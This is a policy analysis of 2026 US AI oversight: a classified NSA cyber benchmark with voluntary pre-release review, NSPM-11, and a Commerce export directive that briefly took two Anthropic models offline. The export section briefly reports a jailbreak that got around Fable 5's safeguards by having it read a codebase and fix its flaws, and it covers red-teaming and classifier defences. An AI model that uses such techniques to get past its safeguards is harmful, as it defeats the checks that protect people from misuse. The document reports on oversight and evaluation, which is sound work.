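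Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist with a background in nuclear safety, called the project security theater. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI*, she argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. Her premise may well be true, but a model might still combine public facts into something sensitive, and a classifier can identify a person with bad intentions even if the model has nothing useful to tell them. The red-team results that would show how much Claude knew are secret, so the public has a fairly precise accuracy figure for the classifier but no measure of the danger it guards against.

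Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but its relations with the government then broke down, and in 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The nuclear work depended on the same goodwill, though the dispute was not about that work. A House bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would write the department's nuclear evaluations into law. It would cover only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

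### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and the guidance issued under it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly.

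Biden mostly wanted testing to show whether a model could help an attacker, while Trump mostly wants to know whether a model will work reliably for the government and whether its supplier could switch it off or alter it without permission. He told the NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by October 3, "at appropriate classification levels". He also asked for a plan within 90 days for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

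Section 4(c) is the main provision on joint testing with industry. It gives the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These may include joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centers. The stated aim is to protect American models, including from distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. A joint exercise could also reveal how well a model hacks, and the Congressional Research Service reads the section as supporting Trump's order of three days earlier. But the section does not require agencies to test any particular model before release.

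The memorandum gives the government a way to pressure companies. Defense and intelligence agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for listed reasons, including testing. The NSA could therefore keep evaluating a company's models after the government had ended its other contracts with the company, if the company was still willing to cooperate.

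Several of Biden's instructions have no equivalent in the public text. It sets no minimum number of models to test before release, no 30-day limit for nuclear evaluations and no duty to send results to one office. It does not mention CAISI, and Trump did not address it to the secretary of commerce. CAISI still has its instructions from Lutnick, and the Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page, describes the NNSA as the government's lead tester for nuclear risk. Those programs can continue under their agencies' own authority, but they no longer have the presidential deadlines that pushed the agencies to share results and finish on time.

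Some of the missing instructions may be in a classified annex, which was due by September 3. Biden's memorandum also had one, but he divided up the testing work in the public part. Trump also required agencies to publish their standard test methods only "where appropriate", so if none appear, outsiders won't know whether the agencies missed the deadline or met it in secret.

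## The June 2026 order: a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before he signed NSPM-11. He told agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to offer developers a voluntary review of any model that passed a secret threshold. Section 3, which covers model testing, fills little more than one of the order's five pages. Most of the rest is about defending computer networks, because Trump was responding to a model that had proved very good at finding flaws in them.

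### Mythos and its limited release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic believed was so good at hacking that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

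Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, which began with roughly 50 partners. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among those that could use it to look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By June 2, the day Trump signed his order, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organizations.

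A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic gave defenders access first. Trump's order follows the same sequence, but puts the government ahead of the selected partners and gives it a say in choosing them.

Cybersecurity had not been a high priority for the administration before Mythos. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) notes that Trump had significantly cut the funding and staff of CISA, one of the agencies he would soon ask to build the benchmark. Mythos and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alarmed officials enough to change the administration's approach.

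### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump canceled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to begin. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

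Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had all spoken with Trump since Wednesday night. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats a different explanation from Politico, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

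Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. The first point was largely true, since five developers had agreements with CAISI by then. But their cooperation was also a reason to think that a voluntary order would not burden them much.

The length of the review was a more practical complaint. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that some AI companies wanted a window of about 14 days. A tech industry source also asked Axios why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, which CISA and NIST usually do. The source wondered whether a developer that had given a model to the US government could still share it with allied countries for their own tests.

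Trump faced pressure from the industry's side and also from conservatives who wanted more oversight of frontier models. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him in a letter to sign the order.

### How the order came back

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were improving too quickly for the White House to put off an order forever. Trump approved the revised version on the night of Monday, June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed the order that day.

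Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the order nearly identical to the leaked May draft. The one important change shortened the government's access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. The drafters also added the secretary of commerce to the officials the benchmark's builders must consult. In May they had named only the director of NIST, who works for the secretary.

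The leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, which casts doubt on some of the reporting. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that the canceled version had "stricter requirements", and that Sacks won both the shorter window and a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. If Sacks won the voluntary framework, he must have done so before the canceled ceremony.

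The earlier Axios story had also described a period of "at least 90 days", while the leaked draft allowed "up to" 90. "At least" would have guaranteed the testers a minimum period, which neither text gave them.

The law firm Jones Walker argues that the administration cut the window by two-thirds because it saw the window as a burden on competitiveness, and that the cut would have been a serious sacrifice if the window had really improved safety. The firm is probably right about the motive, but 30 days may still be long enough to measure hacking ability. The British institute needed only four days to run GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, and Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed the Energy Department 30 days for a nuclear evaluation.

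Fixing the vulnerabilities a model finds takes longer. Project Glasswing's partners were still scanning their software after eight weeks. But under the order, trusted partners would do much of that work after the government's period of access, with no time limit on their own. The shorter window therefore mainly reduces the time the government has to protect its own systems before anyone else gets the model.

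### Section 3(a): the benchmark and the threshold

In section 3, Trump directed the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to build the benchmark and design the review within 60 days, by August 1. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, and the secretary of commerce through NIST.

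Under Section 3(a), these officials must "develop and maintain" a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own model's results.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, the phrase refers to the threshold, the only thing anyone must determine under the previous sentence. But Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) take it to mean that the director decides which individual models qualify. On either reading, the director holds the most important power in the section. The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and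 CISA's director, but not NIST or the Treasury, although both help to create the process.

Sixty days is very little time to write a good hacking test. The British institute spent five months on Zero Energy alone. The NSA may already have done some of the work, if it had built the rapid cyber tests that Biden's 2024 memorandum called for.

The agencies also had to decide whether the threshold should stay fixed or rise as models improve. If they had set it at 22 steps, the average Mythos reached in April on the British institute's 32-step network attack, several developers would have had covered models within three months, because the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps by July. A fixed threshold would eventually cover nearly every new frontier model and create a backlog at the NSA.

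A rising threshold would keep the queue short but would let through models as capable as Mythos. Those models may add less danger if defenders have already used an equally capable one to find and repair their flaws, but that doesn't help the many organizations that don't install the repairs. The order lets officials decide in secret whether to raise the threshold.

### Section 3(b): what developers may do

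Section 3(b) tells the same officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer would be able to do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property would protect the model.
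3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on October 1. The government's access would then run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before September 1 | The developer asks whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer. |
| September 1 | Government access can begin, at the earliest. |
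| October 1 | The developer releases the model to trusted partners. |
| A date the developer chooses | The developer releases the model to the public, or decides not to. |

September 1 is the earliest date, and the developer could hand over the model on September 20 and still meet the order's terms. If officials found on September 25 that the model could break into bank networks, they could tell the developer, ask for a delay and warn the banks, but the order would not let them stop the October 1 release.

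Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, who might then have privileged access indefinitely. The order would not prevent the government and a developer from agreeing to keep a model with the partners for a year. Just Security sees this as a possible way to control the market, although it would depend on the industry's cooperation. Early reports in WIRED and a June 2 story in Fortune (2026) instead placed the review in the month before a model's public release.

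The 30 days of access apply to covered models, but the NSA would normally have to test a model to learn whether it is covered. The order also does not explain how officials get the model for that first test. They might rely on the developer's own scores or test an early version before the 30 days begin. If they test an early version, the government would have some form of the model for more than a month, and that version might be weaker than the finished one. A developer that wanted to keep its October 1 date would be wise to ask by early August whether its model is covered.

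The order also doesn't cover developers that want to release a model straight to the public, since they have no planned release to partners from which to count back 30 days. The drafters seem to have assumed that every company would release to partners first, as Anthropic did.

Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms before agreeing, because sharing an unreleased model carries commercial risks. The Congressional Research Service says participants may also face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. In return, they would get closer cooperation with security agencies and presumably some warning if a model is more dangerous than they thought.

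### Section 3(c): no mandatory license

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Axios reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this language.

The clause gives up little legal power. Trump cited no particular statute in the order, only his general authority as president, which would almost certainly not support a licensing rule for private companies. But the clause is useful in practice, because it directs agencies not to treat the framework as a mandate, and a developer could cite it to an overzealous official.

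The clause in section 3(c) covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Ten days after the signing, the department used that power against Mythos and another Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later conduct a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The conduct did not legally contradict the clause, which never limited export controls, but the clause was a misleading guide to how the administration would behave. Sacks's worry that voluntary schemes would become mandatory looks better founded than it did in May.

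Voluntary rules can also become difficult to refuse without official action. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, the review may become the standard of care, meaning the precautions expected of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out might then have to explain why to customers, insurers or a jury after a cyberattack.

Jones Walker makes nearly the opposite criticism. The framework has a test, an official who applies it and a period of review, but it lacks what the firm calls "the ability to say no". Both criticisms can be right, because the order gives officials no veto but companies may still come to feel they need approval.

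### What the order leaves out

The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model. Trump's drafters chose a direct measure of hacking ability instead of a published computing threshold like the one in Biden's 2023 order. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them, though it usually can comment on a federal standard.

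Trump also set no criteria for trusted partners. Early access to the best model can help a company secure its software, but it may be even more valuable for beating competitors. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market in which favored companies get the most capable models first. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the order doesn't prohibit it or require the list of partners to be published.

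The benchmark measures only one danger, hacking. This narrow scope gave the NSA a task it understands, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wanted the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the ability to speed up AI research. CAISI and the Energy Department can still test for some of these under their own programs.

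The framework is harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. Joe O'Brien of IAPS argues that developers usually use their strongest models internally long before releasing them, and may never release some. The framework's first step could cover such models because it applies to models "under development". But the access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so a model with no planned release has no access period.

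The signed order also does not specify how to respond if vetting shows a model to be dangerous. The day before the canceled ceremony, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft would postpone that decision. Bearman suggested that the framework should at least set clear expectations for how companies act on findings before they pass a model on.

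Trump did not require anyone to report to Congress, whether on the threshold, the number of models tested or the choice of partners. Committees can request this information, and the intelligence committees can hear classified answers from the NSA. But they have to know what to ask for, and most members of Congress don't sit on the intelligence committees. By August several senators had written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

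Finally, the question about allies went unanswered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed it as unresolved in October, when the framework that officials and companies had agreed on in early August was still unpublished. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the administration did not plan to release the framework. OpenAI shared GPT-6.2 Astra with the British institute before the model's November release, so the arrangement evidently does not prevent all such sharing.

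### Deadlines, money and staff

Trump gave agencies eight tasks with deadlines.

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the defense of national security systems first | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Do the same for the Defense Department's systems | Secretary of defense | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives for civilian agencies, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | CISA | July 2 |
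| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | July 2 |
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | August 1 |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | August 1 |
| Expand hiring of cyber specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |

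The order provided no new money for any of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget, and that the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do the technical work on the benchmark. The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency could pay for the tests without cutting something else.

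The government still had far to go in hiring technical specialists. The administration launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring them into federal agencies. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the program had been recruiting cyber specialists for several weeks when Trump signed the order, but had brought in only 10 people in total. It had averaged fewer than two hires a month. The order's 60-day deadline applied to expanding the routes into government, so the personnel office could meet it without hiring anyone.

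New recruits would also need security clearances before they could work on the benchmark. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already hold clearances, whom agencies could call on in an emergency. The reserve would be less useful for the regular work of testing each new model, since its members would have other jobs.

The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. A shortage of testers makes it more likely that the review will be too short, since an understaffed team may find less in thirty days than a good one would in ten. The agency also warns that the review would collect sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, where they would be an attractive target for spies.

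### Should the NSA both write and apply the test?

Under the order, the NSA's director makes the final decision on the standard and, as most readers understand it, on which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects to this combination in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that if one agency writes and applies a secret test, outside experts can't catch its mistakes.

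The published flaws in the o1 and Zero Energy tests suggest that such mistakes are likely enough to worry about. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could lead the agency to clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

Liu would bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These are private or university-run organizations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. Liu names four candidates: a MITRE center for national security engineering, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI or cybersecurity and have the secure buildings and staff that classified tests require.

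The Defense Department would designate the assessors who evaluate models against the standard, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government program that approves cloud services for federal use. Under the plan, NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A company that runs part of the power grid, for example, could then see whether it qualified.

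These centers appeal mainly because they are independent of AI companies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. They are much less independent of the government. Liu presents their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but a center that relies on Defense Department funding may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is faulty.

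Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but calls the burden manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. That may be optimistic given a 30-day limit. The centers would also need the same scarce experts as the NSA, so the plan could move them around without adding many. Bearman favors a broader group of qualified outside evaluators, partly because he doubts that government testers can keep up with the number of new models. That would bring in more people, but many would lack clearances and could work only on unclassified tests.

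The industry has accepted outside evaluators in principle. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But the accord is about companies policing themselves, and it gives nobody the right to check the NSA's work.

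There is a good case for leaving the benchmark with the NSA. The agency knows how skilled foreign attackers break into networks, and a meaningful test threshold has to reflect those methods. It can use unpublished flaws, and it already has cleared staff and secure computers. A single agency can also decide quickly. The immediate consequences of a designation are modest. Under the order, a developer whose model is wrongly labeled as covered faces only a request for up to 30 days of access, which it may refuse.

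That last argument is weaker when the benchmark wrongly clears a model, because the government may not look at the model again until it is in use. It is also weaker if companies come to treat a designation almost as a license, since a mistake could then cost a developer months of sales.

The NSA has a conflict of interest too. It defends American networks, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, and an unpatched flaw can be a way into a foreign computer. If the agency sees a powerful hacking model before anyone else, it may be tempted to keep some of the flaws the model finds secret. Ropes & Gray also warns that foreign developers could face trouble in their own countries for handing a model to an American signals-intelligence agency.

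The NSA seems the right agency to write the cyber tests, because nobody else in the government knows as much about attacks. Liu's assessors would be most useful as a check on the NSA's results. They could rerun a sample of the tests after each decision, so the 30 days would not get longer, and report errors to the national cyber director and the congressional intelligence committees. Trump could order most of this without new legislation. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be even easier, since a list of qualifications wouldn't have to reveal anything about the benchmark.

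## The June 2026 export directive that took two Anthropic models offline

Ten days after Trump's June 2 order invited developers to take part in a voluntary review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to two models the company had released that week. The department addressed the letter only to Anthropic and relied on export-control law, which the order had not changed. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all users worldwide.

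### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company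 had told officials about the June 9 launch date several times and that they had not objected.

On Thursday night, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. The events of Friday, June 12, are listed below in Eastern Time.

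| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. |
| 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government phones and gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter. |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. |

Accounts differ on whether the ninety-minute deadline came with the directive or with the earlier phone call. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group filed in a lawsuit for government records, treats the ninety minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive. The source who spoke to Axios said the deadline was set in the call, so it would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter came. Anthropic mentioned no such deadline in its statements of June 12 and June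 30. The difference matters legally because a phone call creates no license requirement, so Anthropic could refuse the government's demand until the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story on the text. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered a French student in Chicago and many of Anthropic's own researchers.

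The directive applied to foreigners, but it led to a worldwide shutdown of the two models. Anthropic could have blocked users who connected from abroad, but it had no reliable way to check the nationality of people inside the United States as they logged in. It might have built such a check with a few months' notice. Because the order took effect at once and carried penalties, the only sure way to comply that evening was to cut off everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

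### The government's reasons and the evidence

Lutnick did not describe the danger in the letter. The reasons came mostly from anonymous officials. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official told reporters that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. The official also said the letter followed Anthropic's refusal to pause the release.

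David Sacks gave the fullest public defense of the directive. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when the company refused, the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities,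 and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

The retests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. Both strong and weak models can find an easy flaw, and officials needed to know what the same prompts would get Fable 5 to do on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That may well be right, but Amazon would not discuss its contacts with officials, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's description.

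In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a different account of the decision. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak before June 12, its findings are not public. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Dean Ball, who co-wrote the voluntary testing proposal discussed earlier, says CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the affair. By June 30, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that justified withdrawing the model worldwide.

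### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic could now provide it without a license to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, but the government did not publish their names or say how it had chosen them.

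So the version with fewer safeguards came back before the version with more. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they could approve a list of companies but could not vet the general public.

The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

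At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to work beside the testers of those models. It also promised to contribute computing power for government tests and notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

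Some of Anthropic's promises continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, and it might have offered the rest anyway. But it made them while its best product was off the market and the Commerce Department controlled when that product could return. The promises go further than the June 2 order, which provides for 30 days of access but no computing power or staff. Kessler told the House committee that developers now understood BIS could restrict their models if they skipped the order's voluntary process, according to S&P Global. Trump's no-licensing clause does not limit that power.

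### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad power over exports. The commerce secretary may keep lists of controlled items and dangerous foreign buyers and restrict exports based on them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something.

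Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an engineer from India reads controlled chip designs in a Texas office, the designs count as exported to India.

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular transaction now needs a license and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. No earlier letter had cut off every foreign person.

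Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau issue letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

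A letter avoids nearly every check that slows a regulation. BIS can send one without the published proposal and public comments required for Biden's reporting rule, which BIS never finished. Kessler told the committee that a letter also doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

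Court review is limited too. The Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets judges set aside arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their statutory power (an *ultra vires* claim). Such claims rarely succeed. FedEx brought an *ultra vires* claim against Commerce's practice of holding it liable for unknowingly carrying packages that violated export rules. It lost in the district court in 2020 and on appeal in 2022. Judges ask whether the agency plainly exceeded its authority, and an agency can misread a statute without doing so.

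### Is using a model an export?

A control on model weights would have been the easiest to defend, because weights are a file that someone can carry abroad. A Biden-era rule had also put certain weights on the control list before Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025. But Fable 5's users never received the weights; they sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back.

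BIS had long treated that kind of service as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Congress appears to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that power.

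The letter was also too broad. The military-intelligence regulation concerns listed countries, but the license requirement applied equally to a Chinese intelligence officer and a Canadian accountant. Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use.

The government's best reply concerns the model's output. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a user abroad, that answer might be information needed to develop or use controlled hacking software, and sending it would clearly be an export. Officials could not know in advance which prompts would produce such answers, and they believed someone had breached the safeguards meant to block them. On this view, a temporary ban on all foreign access was the only dependable control, and it had to cover every country because a Chinese agency can open an account in Canada. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal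 theory but accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis.

The government could also point to distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. If access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, that access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay answers this well by pointing out that BIS's rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with much effort.

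The argument from dangerous answers seems the stronger of the two, but it justifies a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. It would support requiring a license for exploit code, or for the accounts of people who ask for it. It does little to justify barring a foreign student from using Fable 5 to edit an essay. The interim-controls provision helps the government more, because Congress wrote it for technologies that BIS has not yet listed. But it authorizes controls on exports, so the question of what counts as an export remains.

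A court reading the statute afresh would probably side with the critics on remote access, but the government could still win under the much more forgiving *ultra vires* standard. Challengers would surely cite the tariff ruling of February 2026, because Commerce was again claiming a large power from words that nobody had used that way before. The government would answer that this statute is recent and deals expressly with exports and emerging technology, while IEEPA does not mention tariffs.

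Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control for models above a stated technical threshold, using an existing category for new technologies. This would be more orderly because all developers would know the rule, although the doubt about remote access would remain.

### The First Amendment

People use Claude's text answers to write, study and argue. Preston Byrne, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, considers the user of a language model both a speaker and a listener, so that controlling the model's use means controlling expression. A license requirement is especially suspect because it makes people get official permission before they communicate.

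In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California accepted a similar objection to export rules, holding that the licensing requirements for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the courts never settled the question. Export regulations also exempt published information and software, and the Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on that exemption. However, a model that the public can only query over the internet does not clearly count as published.

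The government would reply that it was restricting what the software does, and that a program that breaks into a bank is not protected speech merely because somebody wrote it in a language. It could also cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok, which accepted a national security justification for forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose its American service. That case helps the government less than it seems to, because Congress had passed a law specifically about TikTok after long study but had not voted on Fable 5.

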